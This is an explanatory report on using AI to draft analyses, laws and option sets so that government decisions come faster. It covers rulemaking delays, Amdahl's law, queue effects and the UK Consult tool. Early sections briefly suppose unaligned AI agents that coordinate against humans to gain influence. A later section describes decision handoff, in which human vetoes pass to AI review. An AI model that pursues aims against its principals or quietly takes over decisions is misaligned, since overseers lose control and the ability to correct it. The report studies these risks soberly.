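# AI-drafted options and decision support as a way to speed up human institutions

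## Why faster institutions are wanted and what AI support means

Legislatures, ministries, regulators and company boards rarely decide anything in one step. Somebody notices a problem, officials collect the facts, lawyers draft a text, the people it would affect send in comments, and a minister, a committee or a full chamber approves or rejects it. The decision then has to take effect. This sequence is a decision cycle, and the time it takes is its decision latency. For a new law, the latency is often a year or more.

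Officials have long eased the cycle with decision support, meaning analysis, drafts or options prepared for a person or body that keeps the formal power to decide. Now that AI systems write competent summaries, forecasts and legal prose, several groups of researchers propose having them do much of that preparation. In the strongest version, people would do little except choose. Some of the interest comes from a wish to save money. The AI safety argument rests instead on the fear that institutions working at their present speed will not cope once advanced AI drives events.

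### The cost of being slow

Institutions are slow partly on purpose. A notice period gives people time to object, and a second reading gives a parliament time to find mistakes it missed in the first. These delays do little harm while the world changes slowly.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the century from 1925 happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour limit would have pushed the government into a far riskier course.

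Faster invention would not speed up people or the calendars of their institutions, so it would do more than make the same events come sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that the century's inventions arrive on their usual dates but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a real example of a scheduling delay. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. The agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this rule may explain the wait, though the 15-day minimum would cover only about half of it. Better analysis would not shorten the notice period. They accept that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, and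 that human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions.

Speed also matters if humans have rivals. Suppose that many AI systems operate in the world and share aims with one another but not with humans. These unified AI agents can act on an opportunity as soon as they detect it, because none of them needs persuading. Humans have to agree first. A government consults its ministries and the industries concerned, bargains with coalition partners and other governments, and then asks a parliament to ratify the result. Each step takes time, and a single unconvinced party can add more. Aligned AI does what its principals intend and pursues no aims of its own against them. If humans had aligned AI exactly as capable as the rival agents, it would find the same opportunity at the same moment but would have to wait for human approval before acting.

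This worry matters because of the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2019. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and every group can copy whatever the AI does, then by symmetry each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and humans together keep 99%. The influence has to be flexible because people do not yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later how to use it. Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail, including that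 AIs may coordinate more easily than people do. The assumption has no term for speed, but copying a strategy includes matching its timing, which a coalition cannot do if it needs half a year to approve a move its rival made in an afternoon.

### Three products and a ministry

Under this proposal, those who now have the right to decide keep it, and aligned AI prepares analyses, draft legal text and pre-evaluated sets of options for them. A hypothetical case shows how these fit together.

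A health ministry learns on a Monday that the only factory supplying its hospitals with a certain injectable antibiotic has closed. Stocks will last six weeks. By that evening an AI system has gone through the hospitals' stock records and the medical literature and produced an analysis of which wards run out first, which substitutes work for which infections, and where the data are thin. It drafts an emergency order that would let hospitals import a version licensed abroad, and checks the wording against the existing medicines act. Then it produces a list. The system has considered some forty courses of action and kept four:

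- import the foreign version
- ration what remains
- pay a domestic firm to convert a production line
- ask a neighbouring country to share its reserve

The AI scores each option on cost, expected deaths, legal risk and days until it takes effect, and importing ranks first. This short list is a pre-evaluated option set, meaning that the AI has generated, filtered and scored the options before anyone in the ministry sees them.

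The minister still has to choose, the treasury has to find the money, somebody has to ring the neighbouring government, and parliament has to approve the order.

Officials can check the analysis against the stock records and the draft against the statute book. The thirty-six options that dropped out are harder to check, because nobody in the ministry knows what they were unless somebody thinks to ask. The products can also be placed on a scale by how much of the deciding they take over.

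| Degree of delegation | What the AI does | In the antibiotic case | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Replies to questions that officials put to it | Works out which hospitals run out first | Pick the questions, think up options, write the text, choose |
| Drafting | Writes text for a purpose that people have set | Writes the import order | Set the purpose, edit, choose |
| Recommending | Generates, filters and ranks courses of action | Offers four options with importing on top | Choose from the list or send it back |
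| Deciding | Picks a course of action and carries it out | Issues the order | Review it afterwards, if at all |

An analysis belongs in the first row, a draft law in the second and a set of options in the third. The rows have no sharp boundaries, and a minister who signs whatever option is listed first has in practice moved into the last row. This drift is called decision handoff.

Governments already have to draw lines on this scale. US federal agencies must publish inventories of their uses of AI and flag the sensitive ones. In 2024 the Biden administration's rule covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes bearing on people's rights or safety. The Trump administration's rule covers AI that serves as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared entries that appear in both years'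 inventories. It found that 175 flagged uses kept a flag and 32 lost it, including machine learning that sorts incoming threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The ministry's list of four would very likely count as significant influence under the 2024 rule, but it could well fall outside the newer one because the minister makes the choice.

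### Who argues for it

Forethought has made the most detailed proposals. In early 2026 it published a series on tools that near-term AI could power, with *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) as the overview. Its starting point is that AI is advancing faster than anyone can foresee, and that people could use AI to reason and coordinate better as this happens.

The closest match to the ministry's system is "deep briefing", from the January instalment of Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026). The user describes a decision in a few words. The system asks what matters to the user, searches email and other files for context, and looks up what happened in similar situations. It works out who has a stake and how much power they have. It then generates options, tests them for weak points, refines them, and returns a brief on the top few and the tradeoffs between them. The reader can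 expand any part or rerun the analysis on different assumptions. Forethought likens this to a tireless chief of staff whose briefs would normally take teams of analysts days. The same piece, which Forethought calls a rough research note, warns against outsourcing decisions entirely, because humanity could gradually lose its power that way. It also names two obstacles to deep briefing. Much of what a decision depends on is hard to put into words for the system, and AI analysis is less reliable in less standard situations, such as the antibiotic shortage with its one factory and its particular neighbour.

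Much of the delay in human decisions comes from bargaining between groups, and briefing one minister does little to shorten it. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes "fast facilitation", in which an AI mediator briefly interviews 3 to 300 people, each in private and at a time that suits them, and presents a summary position. People approve it or object, and the system revises it until it has the broadest support the system can find. The paper also describes "automated negotiation", in which each party has its own AI delegate and a neutral system mediates. In the antibiotic case, the mediator could learn the true size of the neighbour's reserve without disclosing it, and propose a loan that suits both governments. Forethought acknowledges that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiation would need, and that better coordination would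 also help people fix prices or plot coups.

A February instalment of Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), on strategic awareness, adds forecasts on request and automated scenario planning, which would run hundreds of simulations to compare courses of action. Forethought gives speed as a reason for these tools, because AI progress may become too fast for humans to follow unaided. It expects governments and companies to be the main users, and it worries that people will trust the output too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

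The series focuses less on speed, though, than on helping people make better decisions by their own standards, which is the stated reason for deep briefing and its companions. A better decision can take just as long to make. The case for speed comes mostly from MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century and from the rivalry with unified agents, and Forethought's designs happen to help with speed too.

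None of these tools helps a government that does not use them. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, argued in April 2025 that the US federal government was falling behind private firms. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that would regulate the technology. Vaintrob fears that a government in this state could not respond to dangers from AI, and that it would lose ground to any company or faction that had adopted the tools. The argument I find hardest to dismiss

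 concerns timing. An agency that puts off adoption will probably adopt in a hurry later, after some crisis, with no time to test anything or train anyone. Vaintrob sets this beside the dangers of careless adoption, among them that whoever controls the government's AI systems could quietly shape what they do.

Brookings found that 41 federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before and five times the 2023 figure. Some of that growth probably reflects better record-keeping, since agencies report their own uses and the guidance changed. Of the uses whose status is known, nearly 60% were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Slow decision-making is itself one of the obstacles. Federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, so an agency has to guess what AI will be able to do by the time the money arrives.

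Zershaaneh Qureshi makes a broader case in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written in September 2025 for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It builds on Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an earlier case for using AI against the largest risks. Qureshi argues that decisions that once took years might have to be made in months, and that AI could help with two common causes of bad decisions. One is getting the facts or the forecast wrong, which fact-checking and forecasting tools could reduce. The other is failing to act together despite understanding the problem. Here Qureshi cites the political scientist James Fearon, who traces many wars to the difficulty of sharing information and making reliable commitments.

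Waiting for the market to supply such tools is risky because a product can lag far behind the technology it needs. The mRNA method behind the Covid vaccines had been shown to work by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines came in late 2020. If decision tools lag in the same way, they could arrive after the important decisions have been made. 80,000 Hours takes seriously the objection that work on them might also speed up dangerous AI, particularly systems that are good at planning, and recommends that perhaps only a few hundred people do this work for now.

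### A different kind of staff

Leaders have long chosen among options that other people drafted. A minister signs orders written by civil servants, who also pick the three or four options they think are worth the minister's time. The ministry's list of four options therefore takes a familiar form, and the useful question is what changes when the staff is a machine that is fast, cheap and consulted everywhere.

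Because AI support is fast and cheap, a junior committee can get the kind of briefing that only a cabinet could once afford, and can ask for a tenth version the same morning. AI drafting also produces more documents than anyone has time to read. If many ministries consult the same few models, an option that the models tend to omit will be missing from the advice they all receive, whereas separate teams of officials would at least have overlooked different things.

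The AI systems also tend to belong to someone outside the institution. Brookings found that outside contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies gave details. It is also often impossible to trace how an AI system reached a suggestion, whereas an administrator can trace an odd result from an ordinary database step by step.

Automating scenario planning may also take away benefits that people get from doing it themselves. In a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a short announcement of the forecasting and scenario tools, a reader with scenario planning experience objected that the main value of such exercises often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future for a while. The reader argued that with automation, senior officials may lose the skill, and the range of options may narrow because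 people who know things that nobody has written down no longer take part.

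## The stages of a decision and how much time AI can remove

How much time AI support can save depends on how much of an institution's delay comes from work and how much from waiting. A file may take three weeks because an economist is working on it or because it is sitting in the economist's in-tray. AI that works a hundred times faster than the economist shortens only the working time.

Four things use up time in a decision cycle. Labour is the time spent working on the file. Waiting is the time the file spends in a queue or on hold until the next meeting. A legal minimum is a period that a law or standing rule fixes in advance, so working harder cannot shorten it. Disagreement takes time when people whose consent matters withhold it.

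The table splits the cycle into eight stages and shows what happens in each when a US federal agency writes a rule. Agencies write binding rules under powers that Congress gives them, and these rules far outnumber the laws Congress passes. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, counts 2,441 regulations in 2025 against 68 acts of Congress.

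| Stage | In federal rulemaking | What mostly takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agency learns of a problem and its leaders agree to open a file | Waiting |
| Analysis | Economists and scientists estimate costs and benefits | Labour, and waiting for data |
| Drafting | Lawyers write the rule and the long explanation in front of it | Labour |
| Internal clearance | Other offices in the department comment and consent | Waiting, with some disagreement |
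| Consultation | The public comments, then officials read and answer | A fixed period, then labour |
| Bargaining | The White House and other agencies ask for changes | Disagreement and waiting |
| Formal decision | The head of the agency signs | Waiting for one person's attention |
| Entry into force | The agency publishes the rule, which takes effect later | A legal minimum |

In practice the stages overlap and repeat. The White House, for instance, reviews an important rule once before the public sees it and again before it becomes final.

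### Where a federal rule spends its time

Most published statistics measure time from the proposal, when an agency prints its draft in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Yackee and Yackee found a median of twelve months from proposal to final rule and a mean of eighteen, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013). The median in the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* is 401 days, with about 46% of rules taking less than a year and six rules taking more than ten. Economically significant rules, which need a cost-benefit analysis, took 41% longer than average, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. They took 4.4 years when the agency also published an advance notice asking for views.

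The published figures measure time from the proposal onward, so they are a good guide only to how long the second half of a decision cycle takes. They leave out noticing the problem, analysing it and most of the drafting, which is where AI should help most.

The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) sets out the department's steps for the first half. An office that wants a new rule files a request. A working group considers it at a meeting held about once a month, and a council of senior officials, which also meets about monthly, normally has to agree. Once a draft exists, five offices around the Secretary ordinarily review it and should reply within seven days, according to the eCFR's *General rulemaking procedures*, the current text of the same rules in the online federal code. The drafting team then has fourteen days to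 deal with their comments. If the department met these targets, it would clear a draft in three weeks.

Central review comes next. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small part of the White House budget office, checks that a significant draft fits the president's priorities and does not conflict with other agencies' work. Its powers come from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 (text online at ASPE, the health department's policy office). The order gives OIRA up to 90 days. The budget director can add 30 more, and the agency head can request an extension with no set limit. The order sets no minimum, so OIRA could lawfully finish in an afternoon. Review usually takes about two and a half months, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026), the Competitive Enterprise Institute's yearly survey of regulation. Nuclear Innovation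 Alliance (2026) puts the average at 70 days for Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, and lists one, on credit ratings, that had been with OIRA for 358 days.

The comment period is also more flexible than people often assume. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, requires an agency to publish its proposal and let interested people comment, but it sets no minimum number of days. The familiar 60 days come from the executive order, which calls for that much "in most cases". The Transportation Department aims for 30 days on ordinary rules and 60 on significant ones. Comment periods for nuclear rules average 30 days.

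The statute does set a minimum wait at the end. A rule that imposes a new duty may not take effect until at least 30 days after publication, and the Congressional Review Act extends this to 60 days for major rules. Exceptions exist for rules that lift a restriction, and for cases where the agency finds "good cause" to hurry and publishes its reasons. The Regulatory Review's *Predicting Regulatory Delay* also reports gaps of weeks and sometimes months between the end of OIRA's review and publication, before this wait begins.

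Legal minimum periods take up a small part of the year or more needed to make a federal rule. With a 60-day comment period and a 30-day wait at the end, they total about three months. An agency with good cause, such as a shortage of an antibiotic that hospitals cannot replace, could skip both. The rest of the time goes to labour, waiting, disagreement, or periods that a president or cabinet secretary chose and could change.

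The Transportation Department's procedures are themselves a rule, which the department proposed on 16 May 2025. The comment period closed 31 days later with 18 comments, most of them favourable. The department published the final text on 27 April 2026, and the rule took effect 30 days after that. The process took 376 days, 315 of them between the close of comments and publication. The department made several changes in response to the comments, but reading 18 comments does not take ten months, so most of that time must have been spent waiting for somebody to act. AI that read and answered every comment on the first evening would probably have saved a few weeks at most.

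### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this situation. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. Let the whole job take one unit of time, let p be the share of it that speeds up, and let k be the factor by which that share speeds up. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p/k. The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

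S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If half the job takes as long as before, speeding up the other half can make the whole job at most twice as fast.

This illustrative example uses round numbers for a rule that takes 500 days from the start of analysis to signature, including 90 days for both rounds of central review. AI speeds up analysis, drafting and the reading of comments, which together take 240 days, so p is 0.48.

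| Stage | Days now | AI ten times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Drafting | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Internal clearance | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Open comment period | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Reading comments | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| Central review | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Signature | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 284 | 260 |

With k at 10, S is 1/(0.52 + 0.048), or 1.76. If the AI were instant, S would be 1.92. At k = 10 the cycle is much shorter, but it still takes 284 days, more than nine months, plus the 30-day wait before the rule takes effect.

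Most of the time saved comes from the early speedups. Using AI to double the speed of the three stages saves 120 days. Going from twice as fast to ten times as fast saves another 96, and going from there to instant saves only 24 more. A better model may greatly improve the analysis, but past a certain point it barely changes when the rule comes out. An agency that halved its clearance time without AI would save 45 days.

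The example probably overstates how much AI would speed up the decision. It treats all 240 days as labour, but analysis also involves waiting, for example for companies to send cost data. If only half of those days are labour, p falls to 0.24 and ten-times-faster AI leaves 392 days. The example also allows at most 250 days after the proposal, while Cato's median is 401. Two rounds of central review at 70 days each would take 140 days, but the example allows 90. Each of these corrections lowers the speed-up.

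The Texas Workforce Commission (2024), a state agency, provides a rough check from a different government. It plans 234 days for a standard rule, and still plans 171 days if nobody comments and the text does not change, because the periods around the proposal are "fixed and inflexible". Removing all the work of answering comments and revising the text, which is more than AI could do, would make the Texas cycle about 1.4 times faster.

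A target that covers only part of the cycle also leaves the rest unchanged. ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department wants to go from idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. In the example, that would cut 250 days to 30, for a total of 280. The department's own clearance steps would take 21 of the 30 days, unless the offices answered early.

### How the bottleneck moves

Amdahl's law assumes that the stages AI does not speed up take as long as before. They may well take longer, since an office that drafts ten times faster will probably write more drafts, and people still have to check every one.

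The simplest queue formula shows how badly this can go. Suppose an office can check m drafts a week and receives a drafts a week on average. Drafts arrive at random moments, some take longer to check than others, and one team deals with them in order. Then the average time a draft spends in the office, counting both the queue and the check itself, is

W = 1 / (m − a)

weeks. An office that can check 10 drafts a week and receives 8 takes half a week on average. At 9.5 drafts it takes two weeks, and at 9.9 it takes ten. At 10 or above there is no average, because the backlog grows without limit: with 12 drafts arriving each week, about a hundred would lie unread after a year.

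The important quantity is the slack, m − a, which is the number of drafts an office can handle minus the number it receives. An office that can handle 10 drafts and receives 8 has a fifth of its time free and can use it to catch up after a bad week. If it receives 9.5, it has almost no free time, so one long and difficult draft delays everything behind it.

In the 500-day rule, clearance and central review together take 180 days. If 72 of those days are spent in this kind of queue, and faster drafting raises the flow of drafts by 19%, from 8 a week to 9.5, the time in the queue would quadruple to 288 days. The extra 216 days would exactly cancel the time saved by the ten-times-faster AI. The government would issue 19% more rules, each taking as long as before. That would please a minister with a long list of reforms, but it would not help a government that needs one particular decision quickly.

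The queue also grows if checking gets slower. When AI writes the first draft, the checker can no longer assume that a colleague thought about each paragraph. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that an agency must independently confirm that the reasoning in an AI-drafted rule is complete and reliable, and that this could take as much human judgment as an ordinary rule. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, concedes no court has yet tested the argument. If the extra care cuts an office's capacity from 10 drafts a week to 8.5 while it still receives 8, the average time per draft rises from half a week to two weeks.

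So far OIRA has not seen a surge in rules to review. Crews counts 449 reviews in 2025, down from 554 in 2024 and 669 in the last year of Trump's first term. The government's published list of rules in preparation has grown by almost 400 since spring 2025, but GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026) finds the total within its recent range. Crews also notes that reviews took less time between 1991 and 1993 than they do now, although there were considerably more rules. This suggests that the queue formula omits how closely reviewers read, which affects capacity and is partly a choice. An office under pressure can keep m above a by reading less, and its statistics would still look normal.

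### Shrinking what is left

The simplest remedy is to run stages at the same time. Clearance offices can all read a draft in the same week, and OIRA can start while they are still reading. AI can summarise comments as they arrive, so that little remains to read when the period closes. In the example with ten-times-faster AI, if half of the central review runs alongside internal clearance and comments are read during the comment period, the cycle drops from 284 days to 231, and nobody loses their say. The drawback is rework, because if a clearance office objects to the main idea, OIRA has spent its time on a draft that has to be replaced. Rework used to take enough time and effort to justify going step by step. It takes much less when a new draft can be written in an afternoon, and this may be one of the more useful ways AI drafting speeds up decisions. Ascher points out, though, that due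 process bars agencies from fully prejudging an important question before the comments are in.

Some waits add no delay because they overlap with other work. The Transportation Department requires a significant rule to spend six months on the public list before the department issues it, unless officials grant an exception. That period can overlap entirely with drafting that takes six months anyway, but if drafting took 30 days, it could become the longest single wait in the department's cycle.

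Disagreements are harder to shorten. If OIRA and an agency cannot settle a dispute, only the president, or the vice president on the president's behalf, can settle it, and the executive order gives advisers 60 days to prepare a recommendation. AI could write the recommendation in an hour. An AI mediator like the one Forethought describes could also quickly find out what each side would accept, which helps when the sides have misunderstood each other or are hiding how far they would move. It helps much less when they want incompatible things. For example, a transport agency may want a safety device in every lorry while a budget office thinks the device costs too much, even though each understands the other's position. Delay often suits one side, because the old rule stays in force while they argue. The dispute ends when one side gives way or someone senior decides, and a mediator cannot force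 either. Giving it that power would end disputes faster, but would also move the decision from the president to whoever set up the mediator.

Using AI to check drafts shortens the queue directly, and the formula suggests that a small increase in checking capacity can greatly reduce the average time. In the office that receives 9.5 drafts a week and can check 10, AI could find wrong citations and arithmetic errors. If that let the same people check 12, the average time would fall from two weeks to under three days. No faster drafting tool could do as much for that office. If such help halved both clearance and central review in the 231-day version of the example, the total would fall to about 164 days, about a third of the original 500, and the same people would still give or refuse consent.

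This holds only as long as people keep judging the drafts themselves. A clearance office can veto a draft because its lawyers or budget staff may see something the drafters missed. If AI marks a draft as sound and the office passes it unread, the veto has in practice gone to the AI, or to whoever wrote its checklist. The office could then clear an almost unlimited number of drafts with close to no wait. So the version of AI review that saves the most time, and looks like a great success if only time is measured, also amounts to decision handoff.

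The remaining way to save time is to change the procedural rules, and the US government has tried this. In October 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of OIRA, issued a memo on rules that remove or loosen regulation. *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that the memo describes the process as so "ossified" that it burdens the administration's agenda. The memo presumptively limits OIRA's review of such rules to 28 days, or 14 days where the agency is repealing a rule it considers plainly unlawful. It also encourages agencies to invoke good cause and skip public comment in those repeals. Regulation Writers, a consultancy, quotes an exception for complex reviews that deregulate whole sectors and for rules likely to bring heavy litigation.

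Applying the 14-day version to the illustrative rule, without any AI, eliminates the open comment period and the 80 days of reading comments, and cuts central review from 90 days to 14. This saves 216 days, so the rule takes 284, the same as with AI that worked ten times faster and every procedure intact. The exact match is a coincidence of round numbers, but it gives a fair sense of scale. A government can save about as much time with a memo that cuts procedures as with a very good model, and it can issue the memo this week.

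The two savings come from different people, though, since AI takes over work that officials did, while the memo removes commenters and others from the process. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda* explains that, under the memo, agencies may presume that a deregulatory action does not require them to consult tribes or state and local governments. The law firm Hobbs Straus warned in *General Memorandum 25-013* (2025) that agencies might now change rules without the tribal consultation they would once have held. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush and now directs the GW Regulatory Studies Center, worried that the shorter reviews would reduce "analytical rigor, interagency coordination, and accountability". The memo's defenders can reply that a rule the agency believes to be illegal should not survive for another year just because repeal is slow.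 That is a decent argument for the clear cases, but the agency itself decides which cases are clear, and public comment is one of the ways it would find out that it was wrong.

Governments add stages as well as remove them. In February 2025 the president brought the independent regulators under OIRA's review for the first time, according to the amended text in Regulation Writers' *Executive Order 12866*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 70-day wait dates from that change. The Transportation Department's new procedures let opponents of its most expensive rules petition for a formal hearing. Some commenters objected that the procedures would delay safety rules, and the department replied that any delay would be minimal. If AI shortens drafting, governments may use the time saved to add another review that some people have long wanted.

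Skipping steps can also lead to lawsuits. Courts may strike down a rule when the agency ignored an important part of the problem or lacked good cause to skip comment, and the agency then has to start again. Suppose the shortened route takes 284 days and, if the rule fails in court, the agency repeats the work by the full 500-day route. If the chance of failure is q, the expected time is 284 + 500q days, which exceeds 500 once q passes 43%. This assumes the court rules instantly, but courts usually take many months. If the case takes a year, a failure adds 865 days and the break-even chance falls to 25%. The same calculation applies to a careless AI draft that reaches the *Federal Register* quickly with an error that a litigant's lawyers, who also have AI, will find.

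## Analyses, summaries and draft laws written by AI

Governments have tried AI on analysis and drafting, the two stages where calculations suggest it could save the most time, and several have published figures. Nearly all of these measure how fast the AI produced a text, not how much sooner anyone reached a decision. The figures also vary in reliability, since some are forecasts, some are agencies' claims about their own tools, and a few come from tests against human readers.

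### Sorting the public's answers

The best-documented case is Consult, a tool for sorting responses to public consultations by theme. British departments run about 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Officials normally read a sample, agree on a list of themes, and then go through every response noting which themes it contains. With Consult, a language model proposes themes for each question, the policy team edits and approves the list, and the model then assigns themes to every response. DSIT's *Consult*, a May 2025 transparency record from Britain's science and technology department, lists the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no further training.

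The tool's best-known use was in a 2025 review of the water industry in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. These figures come from the government that built the tool, but computer logs and timesheets could confirm or refute them. Twenty-two hours is about a second and a half per response, so the experts can only have checked a sample.

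The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, counted 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through campaigns organised by pressure groups. Only 1,769 people and organisations wrote to the Commission directly. The Commission merged campaign answers to its own questions into the main analysis and dealt with the rest separately. Consult took over the bulkiest part of the reading, but policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups one by one, and those probably held most of the technical evidence.

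The government's main accuracy finding is that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to find a match while each group had one. If a third, equally good expert group agreed with each of the others 55% of the time, and those agreements were independent, it would match at least one of them about 80% of the time (1 − 0.45²). The actual figure would be somewhat lower, because everybody tends to agree on the easy responses.

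A fairer measure is the F1 score, which the government gives in its notes. Precision, P, is the share of the tool's themes that the human reviewer also chose, and recall, R, is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a reviewer marks a response with themes A and C and the tool marks only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The table gives scores from Consult's first three live uses. The Scottish score comes from Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, and the benefits scores come from *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the government unit that built the tool.

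| Consultation | Tool against reviewer | Reviewer against reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Nobody reviewed twice |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits, main responses | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, first round | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, second round | 0.86 | Nobody reviewed twice |

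The benefits evaluation is the most thorough of the three, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses, but its design made one of the main findings close to inevitable. The Incubator for AI reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of cases, while two reviewers matched each other in 65%, and concludes that the tool is more consistent with people than people are with one another. However, reviewers opened each response with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ticks if they disagreed, so a reviewer could differ from Consult only through their own edits, while two reviewers could differ through the edits of either. If two reviewers each independently left 73% of responses unchanged, both would leave the same response unchanged only 53% of the time, so they would have to make many identical edits to match each other as often as each matches the tool.

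The median check took 19 seconds. Reviewers spent longer on long responses, so they were not simply clicking through, but when a tired reviewer leaves the ticks in place, that still counts as evidence that the ticks were right. The campaign responses make it hard to tell whether reviewers approved the ticks because they were accurate or approved them by default. In the first round the tool scored under 0.5 against either reviewer, and in the second, with a single reviewer per response, it scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI treats the rise as improved performance. A better list of themes may explain some of it, and a change in how reviewers checked could explain the rest.

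The earlier test in DSIT's record gives some idea of how the tool compares with people working without it. Two policy advisers each labelled 600 answers, apparently without seeing the AI's labels, and a senior adviser supplied the correct ones. The AI matched the senior adviser on 62% of themes, compared with 70 to 73% for the two advisers, who matched each other 62% of the time. The AI took three minutes instead of six hours, and the advisers made clerical slips, such as skipping a response, in 29 of 1,200 cases. Britain's Department for Transport has since tested a similar tool both with reviewers who could see the AI's labels and with reviewers who could not, which is the design that can separate the two effects.

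The tool looks good enough for the way officials use it. Policy teams mostly want the order of the themes, and in the benefits test the reviewers' corrections moved the average theme by half a place. Only 4 of 140 common themes moved more than two places. Its weak point is rare concerns. The ranking test left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, and reviewers found that 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200 in the single-reviewer round, raised something that no theme covered. One letter from a nurse who has noticed that a rule cannot work on a night shift may matter more than ten thousand that repeat a slogan, and it would be among these rare or uncovered responses.

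### From sorted answers to a new law

The UK government says Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water industry's economic regulator. As a rough check, the Commission's call for evidence closed on 23 April 2025 and its final report came out on 21 July, 89 days later.

In DSIT's test, an adviser needed about 36 seconds to sort each answer. If each respondent to the water review gave five written answers, which is only a guess, sorting all 250,000 by hand would have taken 2,500 hours, or about thirteen weeks for five officials. By speeding up this one stage, Consult may therefore have come close to halving the time between the end of the call and the report.

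The rest of the cycle has gone at its usual pace, and the two-hour sorting job could not have shortened it. In July 2025 the UK government promised Parliament a white paper that autumn and a bill after it, with Ofwat staying in place in the meantime. The white paper appeared in January 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer. On 4 November 2026 the Commons environment committee was still waiting for the bill (EFRA Committee, *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting*, 2026). On 2 December the opposition Liberal Democrats demanded it by the end of the year in *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*. More than sixteen months after the report, Parliament had not yet voted on the decision ministers had announced, and Ofwat still existed.

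The government also forecasts that Consult could save officials 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. Spread over 600 consultations, that is 125 working days each, or five weeks for a team of five. The saving would be worthwhile for budgets, but each decision would come about five weeks sooner only if nothing else was delaying it at the time.

### Bill summaries for Congress

A summary has to meet a higher standard than a theme label, because people will read it in place of the bill. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research arm, writes a short summary of each bill and has fallen thousands of bills behind. Its interim director was "very excited" about a plan to use AI models on the backlog, according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries* (May 2024).

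On 25 June 2026, the new director of CRS, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that CRS had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. She said that less than 3% of the output met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, as FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports. Legis1, which covers Congress, puts the number of summaries at 3,000, so fewer than 90 passed.

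The models did badly in this test, and the judges were people who assess such summaries for a living. However, neither account of the hearing names the six models or gives a score for each, so the average does not show how well the best one did. Because the test ran for two years, some of the models must have been old by the end. If each model wrote 500 of the 3,000 summaries, even a model that accounted for every pass would have passed at most 18% of the time.

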